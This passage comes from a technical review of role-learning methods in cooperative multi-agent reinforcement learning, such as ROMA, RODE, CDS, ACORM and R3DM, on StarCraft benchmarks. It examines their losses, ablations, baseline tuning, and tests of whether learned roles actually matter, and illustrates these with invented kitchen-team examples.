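(The published loss has *q* where the derivation in the appendix gives log *q*.)

The following values show what this loss rewards. They come from applying the formula to an invented team of three kitchen agents. The role match is 1 if two agents have the same role and 0 otherwise, and each pair counts twice, once in each direction.

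| Roles | Dissimilarities | L<sub>D</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 0 for every pair | −6 |
| Two cooks and a server | 0 for every pair | −2 |
| Two cooks and a server | 1 between cook and server, 0 between cooks | −4 |
| All three different | 1 for every pair | −3.55 |

With two cooks and a server, the loss falls from −2 to −4 when *d* outputs a high dissimilarity for agents with different roles. More generally, for given roles, the best output for each pair is 1 minus the role match. Training uses no outside measure of behaviour. *d* learns to output high values where roles differ and low values where they match, as far as the histories distinguish the pairs.

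Without rescaling, the loss is lowest when all agents have the same role, the outcome Wang and colleagues introduced *d* to avoid. If rescaling sets the worst-matched pair to 0 and the best-matched pair to 1, some pair always counts as completely different, however small the actual difference. Rescaling can also reward further separation. For example, unscaled matches of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If the worst-matched pair moves further apart, to −1, the middle pair rises to 0.75 and the loss can fall, although the middle pair's unscaled match has not changed. The loss can therefore favour separated roles even when the task gives no reason for them, though how strongly this affects training depends on how the program handles the rescaling.

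### What ROMA gained in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on six standard SMAC maps and three new ones with larger teams. They trained each method with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. They compared ROMA with five existing methods, including QMIX, and with two modified versions of QMIX. One version gave every agent its own network, and the other added two layers to the value network so that it had about as many parameters as ROMA.

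ROMA won more often than the alternatives, and its advantage was greatest on maps with many agents. Its lead over the enlarged QMIX suggests that the gain did not come just from extra parameters. QMIX learned more slowly with separate networks than with shared ones, so giving the agents more freedom to differ was not enough to produce the gain either.

The win rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. ROMA and its baselines ran on an old version of SMAC and perform differently on the latest one, according to the code description on the *ROMA* page of kandi, a software index. Comparisons within the ROMA paper are still fair in this respect, since all methods used the same version.

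Wang and colleagues removed L<sub>I</sub>, L<sub>D</sub> or both on three maps to find out which parts of ROMA mattered. With both losses removed, ROMA did worse than plain QMIX on two of the maps and never won a game on MMM2, where ten units of three types face a stronger army. Adding L<sub>I</sub> alone helped only slightly, although it could make training more stable. L<sub>D</sub> contributed most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that the team needs specialized roles to make progress on MMM2.

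The ablations are good evidence that ROMA needs L<sub>D</sub> to perform well. They are weaker evidence that the team needs roles, because the version without the losses still draws random roles and uses them to generate the weights of every agent's last layer. Plain QMIX has no such layer and did better than this version on two of the maps, which suggests that the role mechanism hurts performance without the added losses. L<sub>D</sub> might help by creating useful specialists, but it might also help by making the generated weights less erratic or more alike across agents.

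A team can learn to win on MMM2 with one shared value network and no explicit roles, as QMIX does. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SMAC, reports a median win rate of 69% for QMIX on this map, though this figure cannot be compared with ROMA's win rate because the versions differ. Roles could therefore be indispensable on MMM2 only for agents with ROMA's architecture.

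A more informative ablation would keep the role encoder and decoder but replace L<sub>D</sub> with a penalty that stabilizes the roles without comparing agents in pairs. The gain would have little to do with specialization if that version performed as well as ROMA, while the evidence that specialization causes the gain would be much stronger if it performed as badly as the version without losses.

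### What the roles encode

The most detailed evidence about the roles comes from Wang and colleagues' plots of role space at several moments of one battle, in which ten identical Marines fought eleven enemy Marines. At the first time step, while the team was forming an arc around the enemy, the agents' roles varied with their positions on the battlefield. By time step 8, the roles varied with remaining health. The healthiest Marines had roles far from the others in role space and moved forward to draw fire, while the rest moved back and shot from a distance. At time step 19, the roles varied with both health and position.

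These are sensible tactics, and the roles changed with the situation. But agents can also observe health and position directly. Samvelyan and colleagues list the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type of every visible unit among the observations in SMAC. *UNMAS* (2022), a paper on another method tested in SMAC, adds that agents receive this kind of information about themselves. The role encoder could therefore produce clusters by health simply by passing on the health values in its input.

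This alone is not a good reason to dismiss the roles. Any role that ROMA assigns must be a function of the observation, because the encoder has no other input. The encoder would be useful if it reduced a long list of observations to the few facts that matter for an agent's job. For example, if injured Marines should retreat, the team needs a role that depends on health.

The plots don't show whether the role causes the behaviour. Information about health reaches the action scores by two routes, through the role and through the value network's shared layers. The shared layers could learn "retreat when injured" on their own, as they would have to in plain QMIX. The roles would then match the tactics even if they contributed almost nothing to them. Separating the effects of the two routes would require changing an agent's role during a battle while keeping its observation the same.

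*R3DM* (2025), a later role-learning method, is based on the argument that a role should shape an agent's future behaviour. ROMA's two role losses relate roles just to what agents have already done, so only L<sub>TD</sub> trains the role to have a useful effect on the next action.

Wang and colleagues observe that dead agents form their own cluster in role space, which grows during the battle. In SMAC, dead agents can only take the "no-op" action, which does nothing. Their roles are similar to each other and different from everyone else's, as L<sub>D</sub> favours, but they do none of the work. A tight cluster in role space can therefore reflect the rules of the game rather than a division of labour.

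The plots also show only the mean of each role distribution, whereas the agents act on random draws from it. Wang and colleagues keep the variance at 0.1 or more, so the standard deviation is at least 0.32 in each dimension. If two means are much closer than that, the agents will often draw similar roles even though their points in the plot look distinct.

### Positions at the start of a battle

The roles at the first time step raise a separate problem. Ellis, Cook and colleagues point out in *SMACv2*, a 2023 revision of the benchmark, that SMAC's units have the same types and starting positions in every episode. An agent's position at time step 1 therefore identifies the agent, so a role that seems to mean "on the left flank" could equally mean "agent 4".

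An agent's observation may identify it even without its position. In their implementation of QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues append an index to each agent's observation because the agents share weights. If ROMA's role encoder also receives this index, it could assign each agent a fixed opening role from the index alone.

Ellis and colleagues tested fixed assignments by training policies that received only the agent's index and the current time step, so the agents could not react to anything that happened. These policies learned to play well on all but four of SMAC's 14 maps. Their successes include the map with ten Marines, MMM2 and a battle of 27 Marines against 30, all of which Wang and colleagues use as evidence about roles. Policies with full observations still did much better on MMM2 and the 27-against-30 battle.

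The opening roles can still be useful. Sending agent 4 to the left flank in every battle is a stable division of labour, arguably more stable than one that depends on health. But it would be a memorized plan for one starting formation rather than a general ability to form roles according to the situation. Randomizing the starting positions would distinguish the two. Agents would keep their roles in their new positions if roles encode identity, and would take on the roles that belonged to those positions if roles encode the formation.

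The later, health-based roles are less open to this objection, since health depends on how the battle goes, but they are also less lasting. If the healthiest Marine goes in front, it keeps that job only until it has taken enough damage. The rule for assigning the job may be stable across battles even though no agent holds it for long, much as starting positions decided who cooked under the shared kitchen policy.

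### The dissimilarities on MMM2

Wang and colleagues also report the learned dissimilarity *d* between agents on MMM2, where the team has one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, *d* averaged 0.956 between agents of different unit types and 0.078 between agents of the same type. Wang and colleagues suggest that a suitable threshold on *d* could determine when a behaviour counts as a role.

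The large gap between the two averages is not independent evidence of specialization, because L<sub>D</sub> trains *d* to be high for pairs whose roles do not match and low for pairs whose roles do. Once roles differ by unit type, *d* should be close to 1 between types and close to 0 within them. The result confirms that training achieved what the loss rewards and that the agents' histories contain enough information to tell the types apart. Telling them apart is easy, because each observation in the history includes the agent's type.

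The rescaling also limits the result because it makes the largest dissimilarity 1 and the smallest 0, regardless of how different the behaviours are. A team whose unit types behaved almost identically could show the same gap. A threshold such as 0.5 would mean a different amount of behavioural difference on every map, and at least one pair of agents in every team would count as having different roles.

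Measuring policy distance, or counting who healed, who attacked which enemy and who took damage, would avoid this circularity because ROMA's training uses neither measure. Even then, a difference between a Medivac and a Marine would be weak evidence of learned roles, because the game already gives Medivacs a separate job: they heal teammates and cannot attack.

Seven Marines make up most of the team, so the low average within unit types, 0.078, means that they are nearly interchangeable as measured by *d*. Either the Marines did the same work on MMM2, or they divided it in ways that *d* does not capture because the contrast between unit types takes up most of the scale. On the map with ten Marines, roles did separate within that one unit type.

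### Separate roles for identical units

The best evidence for ROMA comes from cases like this, where the units' abilities cannot explain the roles. During training on the ten-Marine map, the roles at the start of a battle gradually became arranged by the Marines' relative positions as the win rate increased. Wang and colleagues argue that this arrangement helps the Marines quickly form an arc, which lets more of them fire at the enemy's front line. They found a similar arrangement among 27 Marines, who have to form an arc without colliding.

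Two of the new maps give even better examples. In one, six Stalkers and four Zealots face 30 Zerglings and 10 Banelings, which explode on contact and damage everything nearby. ROMA's team learned to send two Zealots forward one at a time to set off the Banelings while everyone else waited at a distance. When the first Zealot advanced, its role was far from those of all its teammates, including the other three Zealots. In the other map, the team had six Zerglings and four Banelings. Two Zerglings fought alongside the Banelings, while the other four hid until the explosions were over and then killed the surviving enemies. The clusters in role space matched this split.

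In both cases, units of the same type had different roles and behaved differently, for an obvious tactical purpose. A role encoder that only copied unit types could not have produced this, but one that copied positions could have, since the Zealot at the front observes something different from those behind it. The plots also come from individual moments that Wang and colleagues selected and interpreted. It would help to know in how many battles, and in how many of the five training runs, the sacrificed unit had an unusual role before it began to advance. If its role changed only after it was alone at the front, the role would be a result of the behaviour.

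Wang and colleagues also support their case with the timing of changes during training on MMM2. At the start, the roles were random. After 6 million time steps, the Medivac's role had separated from the rest, and the team had begun to win. Between 6 and 10 million steps, the roles of Marines and Marauders also separated, and the win rate rose further. One would expect this order, with the most unusual unit separating first, if specialization improved the team's play.

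The same order could arise if both changes simply reflected better learning. An agent has to discover that healing differs from shooting before it can play a Medivac well, with or without a role variable, and L<sub>D</sub> encourages separation in the meantime. The plots come from one training run, so they also can't show whether runs in which roles separated earlier started winning earlier. Wang and colleagues had five runs per map and could have compared the timing across them as a modest first test. A stronger test would delay the separation, for example by switching on L<sub>D</sub> only after several million steps, and check whether the win rate also rose later.

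## RODE and later role-learning methods

ROMA computes a role from each new observation and leaves every action open to every role. In *RODE*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) instead limit each role to a subset of actions. They first sort the available actions into groups with similar effects, and each group then defines a role. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on ROMA, give the size of the search as the reason for the change. Learning roles from scratch means searching the same space of joint actions as learning without roles. In SMAC, an agent facing *m* enemies has *m* + 6 actions: attacking each enemy, moving in four directions, stopping and doing nothing. With six agents and 24 enemies, that makes 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, joint actions.

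### From action codes to roles

RODE works in four steps:

1. During the first 50,000 time steps, an encoder learns a code *z<sub>a</sub>*, a list of 20 numbers, for each action *a*. Two predictors combine the code of an agent's action with its observation and the other agents' actions to predict the agent's next observation and the team's reward.
2. A standard algorithm called k-means divides the codes into *k* clusters, where the researcher chooses *k*. Each cluster becomes the permitted action set *A*<sub>ρ</sub> of one role ρ. Outliers go into every set, so that no role has only one action. The sets then stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts 2 million steps.
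3. A role selector, which all agents share, gives each agent a role every *c* time steps. On most maps *c* is 5.
4. Until the next selection, the agent follows its role's policy, which scores only the permitted actions.

The first step minimizes

L<sub>e</sub> = E[Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖ô<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>′‖² + 10 Σ<sub>i</sub> (r̂<sub>i</sub> − r)²],

where ô<sub>i</sub> and r̂<sub>i</sub> are the predictions for agent *i*, and o<sub>i</sub>′ and r are what actually followed. The encoder behind the multi-agent policy distance described earlier had no information about the effects of actions. This one learns from nothing else, so two differently numbered actions with the same effect can receive nearly the same code.

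The codes also enter the scores for roles and actions. The code of a role is the average code of its actions, *z*<sub>ρ</sub> = (1/|*A*<sub>ρ</sub>|) Σ *z<sub>a</sub>*. From an agent's history, the selector computes a list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>*, and the current role's own network computes another, *v<sub>i</sub>*. The scores are then

Q<sub>i</sub>(ρ) = *u<sub>i</sub>* · *z*<sub>ρ</sub> for a role, and Q<sub>i</sub>(*a*) = *v<sub>i</sub>* · *z<sub>a</sub>* for an action in *A*<sub>ρ</sub>.

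Two mixing networks like the one in QMIX combine these into a team value for the chosen roles and another for the chosen actions. The selector learns from the rewards of all *c* steps after its choice.

### Attack, approach and retreat

On the SMAC map corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, the action codes formed three clear clusters: attacking any enemy, moving north or east (towards the enemy), and moving south or west (away from it). On a map with two types of enemy, attacks on Stalkers and attacks on Zealots formed separate clusters. Wang and colleagues plotted one training run for each of these maps and state that other maps and runs gave similar clusters.

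In the corridor battle, all six agents start in the same movement role, which takes them to the edge of the map, where the enemy cannot surround them. One Zealot then draws off most of the Zerglings and dies, while its teammates fight the rest. When the larger group returns, the survivors alternate between retreating and attacking so that they fight only a few enemies at a time.

The tactics are sensible, but the three roles do not match how the Zealots divide the labour. The clearest division is between the bait and the other five Zealots, and "bait" isn't one of the roles. Each surviving Zealot attacks and retreats in turn.

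The movement roles probably help by making exploration more persistent. If an untrained agent moves at random, and each step north or east counts as +1 and each step south or west as −1, the total after 50 steps has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the agent instead picks one of the two movement roles at random every five steps, each block adds or subtracts 5, and the standard deviation is 5√10, or about 16. The agent typically ends up more than twice as far from its starting point, so it is more likely to discover that the edge of the map is a good place to fight. Wang and colleagues also attribute the gain to exploration. They found that agents used the movement roles increasingly often early in training, then less as their tactics settled.

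### RODE's results and ablations

Wang and colleagues trained RODE and five other methods, including QMIX and ROMA, with eight random seeds on all 14 SMAC maps. After 2 million steps, RODE had the highest median win rate by at least 1/32 (about three percentage points) on ten maps, including all nine that SMAC's designers class as hard or super hard. On the five easy maps, RODE typically needed more training than the other methods, perhaps because its agents kept exploring when simply attacking would have won.

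The researchers then changed parts of RODE on the three most difficult maps:

| Actions open to each role | Action codes used in scoring | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of actions with similar effects | Yes | Best (full RODE) |
| Cluster of actions with similar effects | No | Close to full RODE |
| Random subset | Yes | No better than QMIX |
| All actions | Yes | Clearly worse than with effect clusters |
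| All actions | No | About the same as QMIX |

The gain depends on restricting agents to actions with similar effects. The last version still has a role selector and a separate policy for each role, so the hierarchy alone contributes little, and the random subsets show that having fewer actions is not enough either. This evidence is unusually clear for a role-learning method because the versions differ in one or two known respects.

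None of these versions tests whether agents benefit from having *different* roles. One could test this by keeping the effect clusters but giving the whole team the same role at any moment. If this version did as well as RODE, the benefit would come from committing to one kind of action for several steps, which could help a single agent just as much.

### A set of actions or a job

A role defined as a set of actions may not correspond closely to a job. The cook and the server in the kitchen use the same actions, so clustering actions cannot separate them. Two roles could still have different policies if both had access to all the actions, but that arrangement brought little gain in the ablations.

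The number of roles also does not measure how many jobs a team has. Wang and colleagues set the number of clusters, *k*, to 3 on maps with one type of enemy, 5 on maps with more than one type and 2 on maps with only one enemy. K-means returns *k* clusters whether or not the team has any work to divide.

A log of RODE's roles would look stable for a similar reason. With a role interval of five, an agent keeps its role from one time step to the next at least four times out of five, even if the selector chooses at random. Any measure of persistence, such as the repetition index from the insect studies, should therefore use one entry per role selection.

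A practical advantage of RODE's definition is that a trained team can grow, because roles belong to actions and not to particular agents. Wang and colleagues trained policies on the corridor map and used them, without further training, on maps with up to three times as many agents, where they still won half of the battles. They added new attack actions to the role whose actions had similar effects.

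### Finding the number of roles automatically

Zeng, Peng and Li (2023), in *Effective and Stable Role-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration by Structural Information Principles*, object that RODE depends on a well-chosen *k*. They keep its definition of a role but replace k-means. Each action becomes a point in a network, and the correlation between two action codes sets the strength of the link between them. After dropping weak links, an algorithm arranges the actions in a tree, whose main branches are the roles. It merges branches as long as this lowers the structural entropy

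Σ<sub>α</sub> −(*g*<sub>α</sub> / *V*) log<sub>2</sub>(*V*<sub>α</sub> / *V*<sub>parent</sub>).

Here *g*<sub>α</sub> is the total strength of the links that leave branch α, *V*<sub>α</sub> is the total of the link strengths of all the actions in that branch, and *V* is the same total for the whole network. The sum is low when strongly linked actions share a branch.

The number of roles now follows from the action codes, but it still describes how the actions cluster, because the entropy is calculated without the reward or any record of which agent does what. The maximum height of the tree is still a manual choice. A height of 3 worked better than 2 on MMM2, while 2 worked better on another map.

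Zeng and colleagues support their method with win rates rather than observations of agents doing different jobs. Their method did better than RODE, but it differs in both its clustering and its mixing network. It uses the mixing network from QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, while RODE uses the one from QMIX. To test the clustering separately, they put k-means back into their own system on one map. The system did clearly worse, which supports the new clustering on that map.

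### A bonus for recognizable agents

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do without a role variable. Their method, CDS, adds a bonus to the team's reward when an agent's trajectory τ, its record of observations and actions, reveals which agent it is. The bonus approximates the mutual information between trajectory and identity, which, apart from a term for the first observation, equals

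E Σ<sub>t</sub> [log *p*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | τ<sub>t</sub>, id) / *p*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | τ<sub>t</sub>) + log *p*(*o*<sub>t+1</sub> | τ<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, id) / *p*(*o*<sub>t+1</sub> | τ<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)].

The first ratio is high if the agent acts differently from how its teammates would act after the same history. The second is high if its next observation is typical of that agent in particular.

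With four agents, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each agent can be identified from its trajectory. A team of two interchangeable cooks and two interchangeable servers reaches only 1 bit. The same team could reach 2 bits without any change in the work if the two cooks walked round the counter in opposite directions and the two servers did too. The bonus therefore rewards behavioural diversity and even discourages two agents from sharing a role.

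Li and colleagues limit this tendency by computing each agent's score for an action as the sum of two scores, one from a shared value network and one from the agent's own. A penalty pulls the agent's own scores towards zero. Agents can then behave differently where that helps, and otherwise learn from each other's experience.

In a small game that illustrates this, four agents start in a central room and collect dots from four outer rooms at different distances. After training, the agents spread out over the rooms. Their own networks had relatively more influence on the choice of action in the central room and the passages, while the shared network had more inside the outer rooms. So the agents learned individually where to go and jointly how to search. Since the work is the same in every room, they divided territory, which kept them from competing for the same dots.

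On harder tasks, CDS did better than four other methods in three football scenarios and on four super hard SMAC maps, and about as well as they did on two hard maps, with five seeds each. In an ablation on the corridor map, removing the penalty on individual scores left CDS about level with plain QPLEX, on which it builds, so too much diversity cancelled the gain. CDS also did about as well as QPLEX when the bonus rewarded varied trajectories without linking them to particular agents. The second ablation is better evidence than RODE's ablations that differences between agents help, because general exploration did not produce the same benefit.

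On the corridor map, the agents again sacrificed one Zealot as bait while the others fought the remaining enemies. Agents trained with RODE used the same tactic, although RODE defines roles differently and gives no bonus for individuality. The map probably favours this tactic, and agents can learn it through more than one training method.

### Role codes from agents' histories

CDS tries to make every agent recognizable, whereas ACORM, the method that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allows several agents to share a role. A recurrent network summarizes each agent's history, and a second network turns the summary into a role code of 64 numbers. At intervals during training, k-means sorts the agents into clusters by their summaries. The training then brings the role codes in each cluster together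 and drives those of different clusters apart. For agent *i* with role code *z<sub>i</sub>*, the loss is

L = −log [Σ<sub>j in i's cluster</sub> exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*ᵀ*Wz<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*ᵀ*Wz<sub>j</sub>*)],

where the learned matrix *W* determines how to compare two codes and *j* runs over the other agents.

In a hypothetical team of ten, agent *i* shares its cluster with two others. If all codes are the same, the loss is −log(2/9) = 1.50. If *z<sub>i</sub>*ᵀ*Wz<sub>j</sub>* is 3 higher for agents in the same cluster than for the rest, the loss falls to 0.16. It would fall just as far if k-means had split ten interchangeable agents by accidental differences in their histories. Well-separated role codes therefore show that the training worked, but not that the clusters matter to the team.

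Hu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the roles by plotting the codes from a battle on MMM2 in two dimensions. At the start, the codes group most units by type. At time step 12, the Marauders and most Marines form an attacking group, which two badly injured Marines have left. By time step 40, one group consists of dead units. The researchers call the injured and dead units' roles "the wounded" and "the dead". Retreating when injured can be a useful job, but dead units don't do any job. ROMA's role space also had a cluster of dead units.

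The attacking group is more interesting because it contains different types of unit, so the codes do not merely repeat the unit type. The plots do not show whether the codes affect what agents do. The paper defines an agent's policy as depending on its role code, but the pseudocode scores actions from the history summary alone. If the pseudocode is right, roles influence agents only through training, where the mixing network uses attention to weight the agents' codes.

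With five seeds, ACORM had the best win rates on the super hard maps, ahead of methods including RODE and CDS. Without the contrastive loss, ACORM still did clearly better than QMIX, so some of the gain came from other parts of the design. Changing the number of clusters from 2 to 5 made little difference, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues interpret as robustness. This small difference also means that the best-performing number of clusters cannot be used to estimate how many jobs the team needs.

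### Roles that affect what happens next

*R3DM* (2025) keeps ACORM's role codes and adds a reward for roles that lead to different futures. Its example is two drones and two burning buildings. If the drones have made similar observations so far, methods that derive roles from the past will give them similar roles, and both may fly to the same fire.

The new reward has the same two parts as the CDS bonus but uses the role code instead of the agent's identity. One part is high when the role changes the choice of action, and the other is high when knowing the role helps a learned model predict the next observation. Two agents can share a role without losing reward, so the main objection to CDS does not apply.

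To calculate the first part, R3DM compares an agent's action probabilities under its own role code with the average of its probabilities under the role codes of all agents, while its history stays the same:

r<sub>pol</sub> = KL(softmax Q<sub>i</sub>(· | τ<sub>i</sub>, *z<sub>i</sub>*) ‖ average over *j* of softmax Q<sub>i</sub>(· | τ<sub>i</sub>, *z<sub>j</sub>*)).

ROMA's plots could not separate the effect of a role from that of the observation it was computed from. This term can, because it is zero if the agent would act the same way in any teammate's role. The researchers derive it from the mutual information between the role code and the agent's future, given its history. That mutual information is zero if the history completely determines the code, as it does in ACORM's pseudocode, but substituting the teammates' codes gives a useful signal even then. A high value of the term shows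 only that the role changes behaviour, not that the change helps the team.

R3DM's reward covers only one time step into the future. Using two steps did not significantly improve performance, and using five or ten made it worse, probably because errors in the learned model accumulate. The reward therefore does not measure longer plans, though it may shape them indirectly.

R3DM learned faster than ACORM and won more often on several difficult maps, again with five seeds. In an ablation on a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, R3DM without the contrastive loss did worse than the full method but still better than ACORM, so the new reward was more important than keeping the role codes apart. Final results were statistically indistinguishable for any number of role clusters from two to eight, although three gave the fastest learning. With eight clusters, each of the team's eight agents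 could have its own role.

The behavioural evidence for R3DM is one battle in which a Stalker lures away three Zealots while the rest of the team splits into two groups. ACORM's agents attack together in the same situation and lose. This contrast is what one would expect if R3DM's roles produced a division of labour, but it comes from a single selected battle, and the paper's text and caption give different names for the map. Establishing the connection would require counting, across many battles, how often an agent acts as a lure and whether that agent has a distinct role beforehand.

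### Tuned QMIX on the same maps

Zeng and colleagues' comparison is a re-test of RODE by another group. The table gives average win rates in per cent on 13 SMAC maps.

| Method | Five easy maps | Four hard maps | Four super hard maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.4 | 87.1 | 70.3 |
| QPLEX | 96.9 | 89.9 | 84.8 |
| RODE | 93.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 |
| Structural-information roles | 98.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

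RODE's advantage over QMIX survived on the super hard maps, nearly vanished on the hard ones and became a disadvantage on the easy ones. (Zeng and colleagues also state an overall average of 86.4% for RODE, but these figures imply 91.7%, which would place it just above QPLEX instead of below.)

The advantage over QMIX means less if QMIX itself can be trained to do better. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) kept the basic design of QMIX but changed its training, using a different optimizer (Adam), parallel data collection, longer exploration, wider networks and a different way of estimating future rewards. The table shows the best median win rates in per cent. The middle column comes from a comparison that used the same kind of search for settings for every method, and the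 last column comes from tuning QMIX separately for each map.

| Super hard map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX in the comparison of methods | QMIX tuned for the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The first three maps are where RODE had its largest lead. With better training settings, a shared network without explicit roles wins most battles on all three. Changing the optimizer alone raised QMIX's win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points. MMM2 and the battle of 27 Marines against 30 were part of the evidence for ROMA's roles. Tuned QMIX wins on those maps too, although ROMA used an older version of SMAC.

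These results show that a team can win on these maps without a role mechanism. They do not show that RODE adds nothing, because Hu, Harding and colleagues did not include RODE or ROMA in these comparisons, and the same adjustments might have improved both. RODE may still learn faster, since its main results are for 2 million training steps, while the tuned QMIX ran in a set-up that could collect 10 million samples in nine hours. A high win rate for QMIX is also compatible with a division of labour, since its agents can take on different jobs when their observations differ.

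The baselines in the role-learning papers were weak in different ways. Wang and colleagues gave QMIX the longer exploration period of 500,000 steps on three maps, including two of the three where RODE's lead was largest, but not on corridor. They used the older optimizer throughout. The ACORM experiments used Adam for every method but ended the main exploration phase after only 80,000 steps. In the tests by Hu, Harding and colleagues, extending exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised QMIX's win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

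Small leads deserve particular caution. Several methods that beat QMIX in their original papers fell behind it after the common hyperparameter search. QPLEX, for example, averaged 92.5% on the hard and super hard maps, against 94.9% for QMIX. The structural-information method led its closest competitor by 5.5 points on hard maps and 3.0 on super hard ones, about the size of difference that tuning can reverse.

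Hu, Zhang and colleagues also built ACORM on MAPPO, which trains action probabilities directly instead of scoring actions. This version did better than plain MAPPO on six maps, most clearly on the super hard ones, so the improvement is not limited to QMIX. But the developers ran this comparison themselves too, and it does not separate the effect of roles from that of the added attention mechanism.

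### Battles with random units and positions

Ellis and colleagues found that policies trained without observations played well on most of the original SMAC maps, so a high win rate on those maps may reflect a memorized plan. A role-learning method could raise its win rate there by finding a good plan to memorize sooner, without learning to assign jobs to suit the situation. SMACv2, the group's revised benchmark, varies the unit types and starting positions between battles, so a memorized plan no longer works.

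R3DM's results on SMACv2 are less decisive than those on SMAC. In battles of five against five, its win rate matched ACORM's with two of the three StarCraft races and was higher with the third. All the methods learned poorly with ten agents against eleven enemies. *R3DM* reports that its method learned only marginally faster there, though the introduction lists one of these scenarios among those with improvements of up to 20%. CDS earned comparatively low rewards throughout, which the paper attributes to agents developing separate behaviours that do not fit together. Rewarding every agent for being different, as CDS does, could plausibly have this effect.

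SMACv2 would also help show whether role codes identify agents or describe their situation, which was unclear from ROMA's opening roles. *R3DM* analyses a battle from the original SMAC benchmark, where the two possibilities are hard to tell apart.

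## Removing, copying and swapping agents to test whether roles matter

A team can win often and have well-separated roles without depending on the differences between its agents. To test whether it depends on them, researchers have to change those differences and measure the effect on reward. Another method, which takes less work and predates all the role-learning algorithms, checks whether diversity and performance rise together as the team learns.

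### Diversity that rises with performance

Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa (2004), in *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, turn their definition of specialization, as the useful part of diversity, into the formula

S = corr(*D*, *R*) × *D*.

A team's specialization is its diversity, *D*, multiplied by the correlation between *D* and the team's performance, *R*. Diversity is measured by hierarchic social entropy (HSE), and the correlation is calculated across successive moments of one learning run. A team with a diversity of 4 has a specialization of 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and −1 if the correlation is −0.25.

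They applied the formula to the stick-pulling robots described earlier, which differ only in their waiting times. The distance between two robots is the difference between the logarithms of their waiting times, so 10 and 20 seconds are as far apart as 100 and 200. All robots began each run with the same waiting time. Each then repeatedly changed its time, averaged its reward over 2,400 simulated seconds and reversed the change if the reward had not improved. The published curves average 50 runs for each initial waiting time.

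Specialization fell once the robots outnumbered the four sticks, and it was below zero with six robots, where greater diversity tended to go with fewer sticks pulled out. A separate comparison supports this result: with few robots, teams with individual waiting times did better than teams that had learned one common waiting time, but with six they did slightly worse. Teams split into two castes, each with its own waiting time, did nearly as well as fully mixed teams, so two kinds of robot were enough for most of the benefit.

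The correlation between reward and diversity is weaker evidence, because many things change during learning. Suppose a kitchen team's reward is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 at five successive checkpoints, and its diversity is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, so all the diversity counts as specialization. But both agents may simply have learned to cook while their separate networks became more different.

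The formula can also underrate a useful difference. If the agents divide the work by the second checkpoint and keep to it, with diversity at 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the correlation with the same rewards is 0.71. Without the first checkpoint, the correlation is undefined because diversity no longer varies. Bettini and colleagues sent robots through two gaps of different sizes, and those robots could even get a negative score because their diversity, though useful, declined during training.

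Comparing the final diversity and reward of many training runs removes the trend over time, but a third factor can still affect both. For example, a run that explores more may end with higher reward and more varied policies, even if the variety does not improve reward.

The score also depends on how well the robots learn. In a harder version with 16 heavy sticks, each stick needed four robots to hold it together. Li and colleagues expected strong specialization, because the first robot to grip a stick has to wait longest. But when there were few robots, they all settled on waiting about 300 seconds, and diversity was low. In that case, rewarding robots for their own successful collaborations worked better than rewarding them for the team's result, although the signal was noisier. Li and colleagues think the noise helped the robots move away from a uniform solution. A low specialization score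 can therefore mean that the robots failed to learn a useful division of labour. Some scores also changed with the length of the measurement window and the total learning time.

### Four changes to a trained team

To test directly whether roles matter, the analyst freezes a trained team's policies, changes the team in one respect and measures its reward without further training.

| Change | Kitchen example | Meaning of a lower reward | Question left open |
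|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent | The cook works alone | The missing agent contributed something | Would any second agent have done? |
| Copy a teammate | A second cook replaces the server | The team, as trained, depends on having both policies | Could two retrained all-rounders do as well? |
| Exchange two policies | The cook's policy controls the server and the server's policy controls the cook | Each policy suits a particular position, body or identity | Does the team need two policies at all? |
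| Fix or shuffle a learned role | The cook's network receives the server's role but keeps its own observation | The network uses the role in a way that affects reward | Would the network manage without roles if trained that way? |

Copying is the most direct test of whether the difference matters, because it keeps the number of agents the same. The next table gives invented scores for three teams that look equally specialized in a rollout.

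| Policies in the left and right positions | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, server (as trained) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cook, cook | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Server, server | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Server, cook | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Teams A and B lose at least 4 points when both agents have the same policy. Team A needs a cook and a server but works equally well with either in the left position. Team B also needs each policy in its usual position. Team C does as well with two copies of either policy as with one of each, however large the behavioural distance between the two policies.

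The baseline for the mixed team's score should be the score of the better team of copies. Suppose a cook and a server score 10 together, two cooks score 12 and two servers score 5. The mixed team beats the copied teams' average of 8.5, but replacing its server with another cook would raise its score to 12, so the server is just a weaker agent.

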